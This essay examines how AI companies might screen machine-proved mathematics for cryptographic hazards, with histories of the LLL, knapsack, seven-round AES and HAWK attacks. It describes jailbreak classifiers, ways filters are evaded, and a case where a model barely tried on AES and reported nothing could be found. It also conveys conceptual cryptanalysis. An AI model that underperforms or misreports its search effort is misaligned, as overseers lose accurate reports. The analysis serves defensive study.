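The filter needs a list of problems to look out for. For cryptography, the obvious list is the hardness assumptions behind the systems people use, and a first version would be short. RSA relies on factoring being hard. Diffie-Hellman relies on discrete logarithms being hard, either for ordinary remainders or for points on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a rule for adding its points. Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about structured lattices, which are grids of points with so much symmetry that a few numbers describe them. The symmetry keeps the keys small, but attackers may also be able to exploit it.

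Each entry should also list equivalent forms of the same problem. In the RSA example with the number 33, Alice worked out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who learns the 20 can recover her primes, because they must add up to 33 − 20 + 1 = 14 and multiply to 33, and only 3 and 11 do that. So a fast way to compute the corresponding number for any RSA key would break RSA, even if factors never appeared in the theorem. The register can include every known equivalence, but it will miss any that mathematicians haven't found yet.

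### Matching results to the register

Mathematicians label their papers with codes from a shared classification, which has one code for cryptography and another for factoring algorithms. Comparing codes is easy, but it works only if the author picked a revealing one. Searching for keywords covers more of the text, but mathematical words often have several meanings. "Factoring" applies to polynomials as well as whole numbers, and "lattice" can mean a grid of points or an unrelated kind of ordered set.

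If the theorem is in Lean, a program can trace which definitions its statement depends on. Renaming a concept doesn't evade this method, but defining it from scratch in an unusual way might. The method also produces many false alarms, since a vast number of harmless theorems depend on the definition of a prime.

The remaining option is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from examples to recognise a forbidden topic. Techzine's *Anthropic challenges users to jailbreak AI model* describes how Anthropic built one in early 2025. The company wrote plain-language rules about what to allow and prohibit, and had a model generate thousands of example requests of both kinds, including translations and known tricks for getting round safeguards. It then trained classifiers on these examples. They check the user's request, check the model's answer word by word, and cut the answer off when the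 probability of forbidden content passes a threshold. This works well if the developer can produce good examples. That is feasible for chemical weapons, but few people could write a thousand realistic examples of theorems with unnoticed cryptographic uses.

### Question, statement or proof

Filtering the question takes the least compute, because a blocked question never reaches the prover. It stops a user who openly asks for an attack on a named cipher, but it does little when the prover derives something dangerous on the way to a harmless goal.

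Filtering the statement is also quick, since a theorem usually takes a few lines even when its proof takes millions. But a statement filter can't distinguish between the two proofs that 33 is not prime, one of which reveals Alice's key. A filter on the whole proof would find the factors. However, a long proof in number theory involves so many concepts that it would trigger almost any filter for primes, as the 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis surely would have. The most useful part of a proof to filter is probably its list of lemmas and algorithms, because other people would reuse those.

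### What the companies have published

In the joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were increasing safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop "new attacks on widely used cryptography". They did not list the problems covered, describe a design or give a date. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* describes the companies as speeding up the safeguards, so some of this work may have been under way already.

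Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a filter, a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should and shouldn't block. The list runs from ransomware and sabotage of power stations, which the classifiers should always block, to debugging and security training. Cryptography appears once, as research testing of protocols such as SSL and TLS, which Anthropic classes as low-risk. Mathematical cryptanalysis isn't on the list. A new way to break RSA might count as "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't. Anthropic aims to block that, but its discussion of the item is about software. A theorem fits awkwardly into these categories, and into OpenAI's as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the company's highest level of cyber capability by whether a model can find and exploit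 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them.

Neither company can filter what people do with other tools. Since January, anyone who signs up has been able to use Aristotle, a theorem prover made by Harmonic, as Sharpe (2026) noted in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*. Users can also download open-weight models and modify them as they like. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put these less than a year behind the best closed models. If that holds for mathematics too, a filter on the closed models delays a determined attacker by months.

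### Results that name their target

Subject filters work best on results that announce what they are about. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes the two attacks that the company published in July, one on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Any sensible keyword list would include both names. (Whether the December promise covers results like these is less clear, since nobody widely uses HAWK or a weakened AES.)

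The filter doesn't distinguish helpful results from harmful ones. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* reproduces the company's statement about them. One paper contains the quantum algorithm that lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Because all four concern the same subject, a filter would stop the three reassuring papers along with the one containing the attack.

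### How LLL reached cryptography

The more serious failure is to miss a dangerous result on an apparently unrelated subject. The standard example is the LLL algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász. Smeets's *The History of the LLL-algorithm* begins the story in May 1980, when the Amsterdam computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas was visiting Rome and discussed a puzzle with Alberto Marchetti-Spaccamela. The puzzle was whether a computer can quickly decide if a triangle whose corners have fractional coordinates contains a point with whole-number coordinates. A big triangle obviously does, and a small one leaves only a few points to check. The hard cases are triangles so long and thin that neither argument works.

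Hendrik Lenstra, a number theorist, answered at once that one could transform the plane so that the triangle has an ordinary shape. This turns the square grid of whole-number points into a skewed lattice, and one then needs a good description of that lattice. Gauss had shown how to find one almost two centuries earlier.

For example, the arrows (10, 7) and (7, 5) form a basis of the ordinary square grid, which means that adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of them can reach every point of the grid. It's a poor basis because the arrows are long and almost parallel. Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 2). Subtracting (3, 2) twice from (7, 5) gives (1, 1), and subtracting (1, 1) twice from (3, 2) gives (1, 0). Subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 1) gives (0, 1). This procedure, called basis reduction, produces the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which describe the same grid but make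 its shape easier to see.

That October the two men returned to Lenstra's office. Lenstra, who was busy and wanted them to leave, asked why the triangle was interesting. They explained that it was a special case of integer programming, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. Within 45 minutes Lenstra had extended the method to any fixed number of variables. A preprint followed in April 1981.

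Its weak point was the basis reduction, which became very slow in many dimensions. Lovász found a better version while trying to close a small gap in the theory of optimisation, at first by playing with the numbers 1, √2 and √3 on a pocket calculator. Lenstra's method moved any very short arrow straight to the front of the list, which could disrupt all the arrows in between. Lovász swapped only neighbouring arrows, and only when a swap made progress by a fixed factor. He sent his version to Lenstra in a letter dated 12 December 1981. It was fast in any number of dimensions, although it finds fairly short arrows and not always the shortest.

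Lenstra's younger brother Arjen had already found a way to factor polynomials using basis reduction. (Factoring x² − 5x + 6 means writing it as (x − 2)(x − 3).) He had thought the idea "cute, but useless" because the reduction took too long, but it was now fast enough. Experts were so sure that no fast method existed that Hendrik Lenstra spent several days looking for the mistake. Lovász, Lenstra and Lenstra (1982) named their paper, *Factoring polynomials with rational coefficients*, after this surprising result. They submitted it on 2 July to *Mathematische Annalen*, a pure mathematics journal, partly because Hendrik Lenstra wanted pure mathematicians to take more interest in the analysis of algorithms.

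### Breaking the knapsack

Some of the earliest public-key systems relied on the knapsack problem. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* defines it as deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. Lenstra's *Integer Programming and Cryptography* explains the simplest such system, by Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman, which also works with small numbers.

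The receiver starts with a secret list, say 2, 3, 7, 14, in which each number is larger than the sum of the ones before it. To disguise the list, she multiplies each number by 17, takes the remainder on division by 31, and publishes the results, 3, 20, 26, 21. To send her the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, Bob adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 50. She multiplies 50 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder on division by 31, which is 23. Working backward through her secret list, she subtracts 14 to get 9, subtracts 7 to get 2, skips 3 because it is too large, and subtracts 2 to get 0. So Bob used the first, third and fourth numbers. An eavesdropper who has only the public list seems to face a real knapsack problem, with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to try if the list has a hundred numbers.

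Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, noticed that the eavesdropper doesn't need the receiver's 11 and 31, because any two numbers in nearly the same ratio will do. For example, multiplying the public list by 16 and taking remainders on division by 45 gives 3, 5, 11, 21, where each number is again larger than the sum of the earlier ones. The total of 50 becomes 35, which is 21 + 11 + 3, and this reveals the message. Finding a suitable ratio for a real key is an integer programming problem with only a few variables, which Lenstra's method solves. *Knapsack Code Broken*, a news item posted by dhp in May 1982, dates Shamir's discovery to 20 April, about ten weeks before the LLL paper went to the journal.

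Attackers then used Lovász's faster reduction on more complicated knapsack systems. According to *The Two Faces of Lattices in Cryptology*, the reduction's relevance to cryptology "was immediately understood". Lenstra wrote in 1984 that he had not heard of anybody running the integer programming method on a computer, and that its practical value outside cryptography seemed rather limited.

Suppose someone had run a subject filter in 1981 that flagged factoring and the knapsack problem. The title of Lenstra's preprint, *Integer programming with a fixed number of variables*, matches neither. The reviewing service zbMATH classifies the LLL paper under fields and polynomials. A keyword search for "factoring" would have caught it, but only because it is about factoring polynomials. A reviewer would then have cleared it, since factoring polynomials doesn't help anyone factor whole numbers. That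 reasoning stopped holding in 1996, when Don Coppersmith used LLL to recover RSA keys from half the digits of one of the primes.

A precise target statement would also have missed Shamir's attack on the knapsack cipher if it had specified a fast solution to the general knapsack problem. *Scientific American* reported in August 1982 that Shamir had found such a solution, but Lenstra points out that he hadn't, and the general problem is NP-complete. Shamir's attack worked because the cipher's knapsacks were special. The register therefore has to list the particular problem that a system relies on, not the famous hard problem it resembles.

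The keyword "knapsack" would also have raised false alarms. Van Hoeij's *Factoring polynomials and the knapsack problem* has two alarming words in its title, but its purpose is algebra: it uses lattice reduction to factor polynomials that had been far out of reach.

A filter could have caught the LLL paper. After 20 April 1982, a diligent keeper of the register could have added integer programming and then basis reduction, and the paper would have matched in July. But that update would have depended on Shamir's attack. A filter updated after each attack catches later work in the same line but misses the paper that started it.

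### Four real alarms in 504

Even a filter with good error rates produces mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are in mathematics, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose that 50,000 papers appear in a year and 5 are hazardous. The filter catches 80% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 4 hazardous papers and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 126 flagged papers is hazardous, and it misses one hazardous paper. If a specialist needs a day for each flagged paper, reading them all takes more than two working years.

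Improving the catch rate hardly changes the odds that a flagged paper is dangerous. A filter that caught all 5 hazards would flag about 505 papers, and roughly 1 in 101 would be dangerous. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% helps much more. The filter would still catch 4 hazards but would flag only 50 harmless papers, so about 1 flagged paper in 14 would be dangerous and the specialist would finish in under three months.

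A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is ambitious. Techzine reports that Anthropic's 2025 classifier blocked 95% of 10,000 attempts to extract forbidden answers and raised refusals of innocent queries by 0.38%. Those rates would give about 1 real hazard in every 41 flagged papers, but the classifier had many examples to learn from. A broad subject filter would do far worse. If number theory made up 5% of all papers, flagging the whole field would leave about 2,500 to read.

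The workload looks more manageable for a single company. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would have produced about 7 false alarms. The true rate might be higher because AI companies favour famous problems in fields like number theory.

The 80% catch rate also doesn't show which hazards the filter misses. A paper called "A faster attack on AES" is easy to catch, but its author already knows what it is for and could have warned people without a filter. The missed papers are more likely to resemble Lenstra's preprint, whose author didn't know what it could be used for. A filter could therefore catch 80% of hazards while its operators learn almost nothing new.

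### Stopping the defenders

A filter that blocks results also keeps them from people who need the same mathematics to make systems safer. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic point out that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. For example, Benny Chor and Ron Rivest designed a new knapsack system with earlier knapsack attacks in mind. In *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* (1985), they single out an attack by Lagarias and Odlyzko as the strongest because it makes no assumption about how the system was built. If that attack had been suppressed, they could not have taken it into account. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey makes a similar point about AI in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, saying that new mathematics may expose weaknesses in future encryption or suggest better ways to protect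 it.

The broadest filter is to stop working on the subject. According to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied, in effect, that adversaries would make the same discoveries anyway. That argument is self-interested, but the history of LLL somewhat supports it, since Lenstra and Lovász came to basis reduction from quite different problems.

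Filters in other fields have caught harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the system switched to a weaker model in response to the question "What is protein?" Anthropic corrected that within days, but some overblocking is deliberate. The company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to let through only requests that look clearly safe, and it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A number theorist's question about discrete logarithms might never meet that standard.

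Flagging a result for human review does less damage than blocking it, and so does exempting approved people from the block. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into Claude's filter and getting approval a few days after applying. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers of access, with target waiting times of two days for the lowest and two weeks for the middle one. The company designed them for people who defend or test computer systems, so cryptanalysts would not fit in easily. To qualify for the middle tier, for instance, an organisation's own testing team must confirm that somebody with authority over each system has approved the test in advance, but nobody is in a position to approve work on a mathematical problem such as factoring.

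## Searching for a result's harmful consequences

In a consequence check, the screener asks what each new result makes possible. People or machines search for harmful statements that the result makes easier to reach, which is something like an experimental test for hazard as defined by effort. Someone who read the LLL paper in July 1982 and asked what fast basis reduction made possible would have had a better chance of spotting the danger than someone who looked up the paper's subject.

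### Two runs with the same budget

The screener writes a target statement H in Lean and gives a theorem prover a fixed amount of computing time to prove it from published mathematics. The screener then runs the prover again for the same amount of time, but also lets it use the new result P and P's lemmas and code. Provers make random choices, so the screener repeats both tests many times. If the prover proves H in 2 attempts out of 100 without P and in 30 out of 100 with it, P makes H much easier to prove.

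Current provers can work this way. Harmonic's prover, described in *Aristotle* (2025), accepts a file of proved lemmas and can use them on its next target. The system becomes more powerful when it also drafts lemmas that might help prove a target and tries to prove those first. In a consequence check, P would serve as such a lemma, but it would already be proved.

The attempts without P show what the prover could already do. If it reaches H 40 times without P and 42 times with it, P adds almost nothing. But the screener has learned that anyone with the same prover can break the system, which is much worse than finding a hazardous paper.

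The comparison can mislead if the prover is the same model that produced P. With a generous budget, the model may prove P again on its way to H, making the two counts similar. That result is accurate for attackers who also have the model, since they could prove P themselves, but it understates how much publication would help everyone else. Repeating the check with a weaker, publicly available prover would show the difference.

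In most cases the prover will probably fail on every attempt, with or without P, because a full break of RSA is too far off for one more theorem to make it feasible. Screeners therefore need easier targets, such as shorter keys or a cipher with some of its layers removed, so that they can detect progress before anyone can use it to do damage.

### Consequences nobody listed

A theorem prover can only try to prove targets that someone has written down, and nobody had listed Shamir's 1982 attack on the knapsack cryptosystem before he found it. Consequence finding, a branch of automated reasoning, needs no target. The program starts from a set of statements and derives what follows from them.

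Suppose a database contains two facts. The first is that if basis reduction is fast, then integer programming with few variables is fast. The second is that if integer programming with few variables is fast and a cipher's public list is an increasing list in disguise, then an eavesdropper can read the messages. Now someone adds the main result of the LLL paper, that basis reduction is fast. Resolution combines this with the first fact to derive that integer programming with few variables is fast. Combining that with the second fact produces a warning that if a cipher's public list is an increasing list in disguise, an eavesdropper can read the messages.

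A program that reported everything would bury this warning among countless other consequences. Inoue's 1991 paper *Consequence-Finding Based on Ordered Linear Resolution* narrowed the task to finding consequences with a chosen property. For example, the screener might ask only for statements about disguised lists and readable messages, and would get back only the warning. An ordinary proof search can miss the warning because it tries to cancel every part of a statement until only a contradiction remains. Inoue's method has an extra rule for skipping the parts that belong in the answer. This suits a screener, who can name the parts of a cipher without guessing how it will fail.

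Even for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", the number of consequences can be enormous. In *Efficient Consequence Finding* (2001), Simon and del Val avoided part of this problem by storing the consequences in a diagram instead of listing them one by one. Consequences with the same beginning or ending share that part of the diagram. On one artificial problem, their program found 3.7 × 10⁷¹ consequences in five and a half minutes on a 400-megahertz Pentium II, not counting any that a shorter one already covered. A puzzle about pigeons and pigeonholes took slightly longer, though it had only 17,085 consequences. A computer can therefore sometimes handle a huge number of consequences, but the screener still has to ask for few enough to read.

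The LLL example also hides a difficulty, because its database already contained Shamir's discovery, the link between integer programming and the cipher. That link follows from the cipher's definition, but a database of headline results wouldn't contain the steps needed to derive it.

A prover could generate such steps itself. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a system that derives theorems from axioms without a goal, and rates a lemma as valuable if it would shorten many of the proofs already generated. This rating is a sensible way to find useful lemmas, but it is unrelated to whether a lemma could cause harm.

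It is also unclear how well anyone can predict a theorem's uses from the theorem itself. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) trained a model on the results that mathematicians single out. When comparing theorems within a field, the model ranked those that contributors to Lean's main library had marked as main results above unmarked ones 78% of the time. Predicting which results in a paper other researchers would later cite was much harder. A combination of similar measurements and a language model's assessment ranked a cited result above an uncited one only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It is probably no easier to predict how a criminal would use a theorem.

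### Targets that mean something else

When a screener does write down a target, the Lean version may not match what the screener meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that Lean's checker can't rule out this mismatch, since it guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Such mistakes are common enough to distort research. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a standard collection of mathematics problems in Lean and found missing brackets, wrong library functions, and goals much easier than the originals.

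A target that is too easy inflates a model's score in a benchmark, but it does little harm in a consequence check, because the prover derives it at once without P and the screener notices. A target that is accidentally false is much more dangerous, because no sound prover will derive it and so every result passes the check.

For example, suppose the target is that a certain program splits every 600-digit number into two factors, both greater than 1, within a day. No program can do this, because some 600-digit numbers are prime. The screener should have limited the claim to products of two large primes. Omitting "both greater than 1" would instead make the splitting trivial, since every number is 1 times itself.

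Screeners can catch many of these errors by giving the prover an assumption that should be enough to reach the target. In the RSA example with the number 33, anyone who learns the number 20 can recover Alice's primes. So the screener can have the prover assume a fast method for computing the corresponding number for every RSA key, then check whether the prover reaches the target. If it can't, either the target is wrong or the prover is too weak to be worth running.

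### The attack on seven-round AES

Even with a correct target, whether the check finds a harmful consequence depends on how hard the prover searches. The best public evidence of this comes from the improved attack on a weakened version of AES that Anthropic published in July 2026.

AES-128 encrypts 16-byte blocks in ten rounds of scrambling. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The previous best comparable attack on seven rounds dated from 2013 and took about as much work as 2⁹⁹ encryptions. In that attack, the attacker prepares an enormous table that describes the middle four rounds, guesses nine bytes of key material to peel off the outer rounds, and looks for a match in the table. Since a byte has 256 possible values, guessing one fewer byte cuts the number of combinations by a factor of 256. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via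 the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini) explains how the new attack avoids one guess.

As an example with ordinary numbers, suppose the table contains the list 2, 5, 11 and the attacker sees 7, 16, 34, which is the same list after someone multiplied every number by one unknown amount and then added another. Comparing the gaps between numbers is quicker than trying every possible multiplier. The gaps are 3 and 6 in the table's list and 9 and 18 in the attacker's. The second gap is twice the first in both lists, so the attacker can match them without knowing either amount.

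In seven-round AES, one of the unknown bytes acts on the attacker's data in much this way, after some rearrangement with reciprocals. The new attack uses a fingerprint that, like the ratio of the gaps, stays the same whatever the byte is. Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way takes so much work that it cancels the saving, so the attack also uses several shortcuts. These reduce the work to between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴ encryptions, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts.

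The attack doesn't put anyone's data in danger, because it requires 2¹⁰⁵ specially chosen blocks, all encrypted with the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports that just transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the search went, which is the part that matters for screening. In the first runs, the model, Claude Mythos Preview, barely tried. It wrote that it had found nothing because such a heavily studied cipher had no easy weaknesses to find, and that the researcher would have to change the target to get a different outcome. The researcher answered that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote the software that ran its agents to instruct them to look for really new ideas, and it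 found some that helped against six rounds of the cipher.

The researcher then asked for an attack on seven rounds. Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, none with any mathematics. One refused Claude's suggestion to switch to another cipher, and the others told it to stop looking for easy attacks. The key idea came after about three days, and Claude finished the attack a few days later. By then it had produced a billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and the computing had cost roughly $100,000.

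Everything needed to find this consequence was already public. The attack was published in 2013, and the algebraic structure that makes the fingerprint work dates from the design of AES in the 1990s. Specialists missed this consequence of their own published work for thirteen years, which is a good argument for using machines to search for such consequences.

A screener who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that a leading model had examined AES and found no improvement. About a week later, only the instructions and the amount of work had changed, not the model or the cipher. "Nothing found" may therefore mean that the prover hardly searched. Any such report should state how much computing the prover used and which ideas it pursued, and someone should have pushed the prover at least as hard as Anthropic's researcher did. Individual agents can also give up too early. In the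 work on HAWK, one agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work.

One success doesn't show how often persistence succeeds, and this search was for an attack, with no new theorem to test. But it gives a rough idea of the cost. At $100,000 a search, checking each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts against a single target would cost about $72 million, plus another $100,000 for a comparison search without any of them.

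### A month of checking

A model told to find something may also report an attack that doesn't work. Checking the AES attack took much longer than finding it. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident in it, because an attack that takes 2⁸⁹ steps can't be tested by running it.

Nasr and Carlini ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with 24-bit keys and recovered all eight keys they tried. On seven-round AES, they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but only by using their knowledge of the key to skip the two steps that required too much computation to run. When they timed the main operations on a real processor, the new attack came out about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 times faster after they gave the older attack the same programming improvements.

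Nasr and Carlini also proved a theorem in Lean implying that a wrong guess will almost never produce a matching fingerprint. The theorem covers the complete fingerprint, but the attack stores only its first 13 bytes. The theorem also assumes that wrong guesses produce data that look random, which experiments support but nobody has proved. Nasr and Carlini say that they can't prove the property they need. A check for harmful consequences that accepted only Lean proofs would therefore have reported nothing, even with the attack already written down.

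### Keeping up with attackers

If the usual beliefs in complexity theory hold, no method of finding harmful consequences can be both fast and always right. But attackers face the same limits, and a consequence that nobody can find does no harm, so a screener needs to find only what attackers can find.

This is a good answer to the claim that screening is impossible in principle. In practice, matching the attackers is harder than it sounds, partly because luck matters. If the prover had a 3% chance of success on each attempt, a screener who ran it 100 times would still see no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers around the world who then made 200 similar attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. They may also have something the screener lacks, such as an unpublished attack that needs only one more lemma.

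Attackers also have more time. They can keep studying a published theorem as provers improve, while a check before release can use only the provers available at the time. According to Anthropic, language models went in a single year from being unable to attack the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. A paper that passed a good-faith check at the start of that year might have failed one at the end.

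The screener's main advantage is a head start. A company can run the check before anyone outside has seen the result, with a model that outsiders don't have yet, and can spend more on it than most attackers could. If the check finds nothing, the company has some reason to think that nobody with similar tools and a similar budget will soon find a harmful consequence. But the company would have to repeat the check as provers improve, and if a later check finds harm after the result is published, the company can only warn people.

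### Censors and refusals

Database researchers have a more developed theory of what people can deduce from the information they receive. In controlled query evaluation, a program called a censor checks each question a user asks and withholds the answer if it would let the user deduce a secret. Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* describes a censor that keeps a log of what the user knows. Before answering, it tests what the user could deduce by combining the log with each possible answer.

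Suppose the user knows that a job applicant has at least one of AIDS, cancer and influenza, and the secret is that the applicant has cancer. The user asks about AIDS, and the censor truthfully answers no. If the user then asks about influenza, another no would reveal that the applicant has cancer, so the censor has to refuse. It also has to refuse if the truthful answer is yes, although that answer would be harmless. Otherwise a user who knew the censor's rules could infer from a refusal that the answer was no, and so that the applicant has cancer. Biskup and Weibert prove that, under their assumptions, their censor makes no more of these extra refusals than it must.

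The order of the questions matters here. If the user had started with influenza, the censor would have answered that question and refused the one about AIDS. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids this arbitrary choice by releasing only the answers that every optimal censor would release, where a censor is optimal if it can't safely release anything more. Under this approach, both answers in the example would stay hidden.

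Biskup and Weibert's guarantee doesn't carry over to mathematics if published mathematics is treated as the log, the new theorem as the answer and the harmful target as the secret. The guarantee requires that the user's initial knowledge not already imply the secret. In mathematics, the log would start with the axioms, which imply the target if it is a theorem. Under the guarantee, the database might also, for all the user can tell, be a different one in which the secret is false. There is no alternative arithmetic in which a bank's RSA number has different prime factors, so the censor would have nothing to protect.

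A version for mathematics would have to protect what the user can't work out in a reasonable time. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill (2018) suggest that their general definition of secrecy might extend to reasoners with limited resources. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) concludes that security research based on the logic of knowledge can't progress much further without a better understanding of such reasoners.

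The problem with refusals, however, applies directly to mathematics. Suppose a company announces the titles of 722 manuscripts and then publishes all but one, which is about continued fractions. If everybody knows that the company withholds only papers that fail a consequence check, the omission reveals that continued fractions lead to something dangerous. An attacker may not need much more than that, since the researcher in the AES case supplied no mathematics and only had to tell the model to keep trying.

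The database censor keeps its refusals from revealing the answer by refusing no matter which answer is true. A company could do something similar by withholding every paper on certain subjects, whatever the consequence check finds. A refusal would then reveal only that the paper was on one of those subjects. In this respect a subject filter is safer than a consequence check, though it holds back many more harmless papers.

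### When the search succeeds

A successful consequence check creates the danger that the screener was worried about, because someone has now written down how to use the theorem to break a cipher, which nobody knew before. The NSA's tool for exploiting Windows caused havoc after it leaked. An office that searched for attacks all year would accumulate many such secrets, and its prover would also be worth stealing. In July Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw with immediate real-world effects, and said that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

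People usually defend searching for an attack by saying that attackers would have found it anyway. If so, the search adds little danger and gives defenders time to prepare. But if attackers wouldn't have found it for ten years, the screener has created the only copy of an attack that might have stayed unknown until the cipher was out of use. A search much weaker than the attackers' will miss what they find, but the budget for a check can also be too large, because a much stronger search will produce attacks that nobody else was close to finding.

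The objection to searching is weakest when the result is about to be published, because publication makes the theorem available to every future attacker and the check may be the last chance to prevent that. The objection is stronger when nobody needs the result soon, which is probably true of many machine-made lemmas. Leaving such a lemma unpublished and unexamined avoids both the danger of releasing it and the danger of discovering its harmful uses, at least until someone else proves it.

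Screeners can also reduce the risk by stopping at weakened targets. Defenders learned something about AES's safety margin from the attack on its seven-round version, which thieves could not use. Some risk remains, since the techniques may one day extend to the full cipher, which is partly why cryptographers study weakened ones. A more drastic option is to record only the verdict and delete the attack, but then nobody could check whether the attack worked. Checking the AES attack took two people nearly a month, even with every detail available.

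## Tracking harmless lemmas that combine

In the problem of aggregation, two or three results that are harmless individually combine to produce a hazard. A screener who runs a consequence check on each result separately can miss the hazard and pass them all.

The toy prover with 10 choices at each step shows how this happens. It needs about twelve days to search for a 12-step proof of a harmful target H. Suppose the screener holds back any lemma that makes this search more than 5,000 times faster. One day a lemma arrives that does the work of four steps, so a searcher who can cite it has 9 steps left and finishes in about 17 minutes. That is only 1,000 times faster, and the lemma passes. A month later another lemma arrives that does the work of four other steps. It too would make the original search 1,000 times faster, so it passes as well. With both in print, 6 steps remain and the search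 takes one second, a million times faster than at the start. (These figures ignore the extra choices that the lemmas add at each step.)

Keeping the background library up to date doesn't solve this. When the later lemma arrives, the search already takes 17 minutes, and cutting that to one second is again a 1,000-fold speedup. The screener has to compare each new lemma with the library from before any of the releases. Even then, the screener raises an alarm only at the last lemma, when the earlier ones are already public and someone else may be about to supply the missing one.

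### The missing symmetry in HAWK

One of the two attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026 used a combination of this kind to break HAWK, a signature scheme. Users sign messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The secret key is a set of arrows that form a basis of an ordinary grid, and the public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them.

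For example, suppose the owner keeps the arrows (10, 7) and (7, 5) from the LLL example secret and publishes 10² + 7² = 149, 7² + 5² = 74 and 10 × 7 + 7 × 5 = 105. An attacker wants to find combinations of the two secret arrows that have length 1, because these show how the arrows sit in the grid. This is easy in two dimensions, but the grid in HAWK-256, the smallest version, has 512.

A symmetry of the grid, which mathematicians call an automorphism, moves every grid point to a grid point and keeps all distances the same. One example is swapping the horizontal and vertical coordinates. In terms of the secret arrows, this swap turns *a* copies of the first and *b* copies of the second into −35*a* − 24*b* copies of the first and 51*a* + 35*b* copies of the second. An attacker who learned that rule could look for points that the swap leaves in place. These satisfy *a* = −35*a* − 24*b*, and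 the smallest nonzero solution is *a* = 2, *b* = −3. This gives 2 × (10, 7) − 3 × (7, 5) = (−1, −1), which is nearly as short as an arrow in the grid can be. The attacker finds it by solving one equation, without searching the plane.

In June 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that a similar trick works in HAWK's many dimensions. Any symmetry outside a small, known family leads to a part of the grid that has at most half the dimensions and contains an arrow no longer than √2. An attacker can compute a working key from this arrow and the known symmetries. The number of operations needed to find short arrows grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension reduces that number to roughly its square root.

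For HAWK-256, anyone could compute 1,024 of the grid's more than 10¹³²⁰ symmetries from the public key, but nobody had one beyond those. Van Gent and Pulles wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security, and they meant the work partly as reassurance. In 2024 other researchers had found a symmetry that broke one of HAWK's original hardness assumptions, and the designers had amended the assumption to allow for it. If yet another symmetry were easy to find, the new theorem would make a supposedly hard problem much easier, so van Gent and Pulles took the theorem as evidence that no other symmetry was easy to find. They conceded that it might equally mean the problem was easier than people thought.

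All of this was done openly. Pulles, who had helped design HAWK, presented the theorem in September 2025 at a conference of NIST, the agency running the competition that HAWK had entered (Pulles, 2025, *Hawk*). Almost any screener would have approved the paper, and rightly, because it showed reviewers where to look in a design that was still unfinished.

Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis explain how it arises. HAWK's coordinates come in blocks that behave like polynomials in a symbol ζ, where ζ²⁵⁶ = −1 in the smallest version. Earlier attacks on related problems had replaced ζ with 1/ζ, but Claude replaced it with −ζ. This flips the sign of the odd powers, so 3 + 5ζ becomes 3 − 5ζ.

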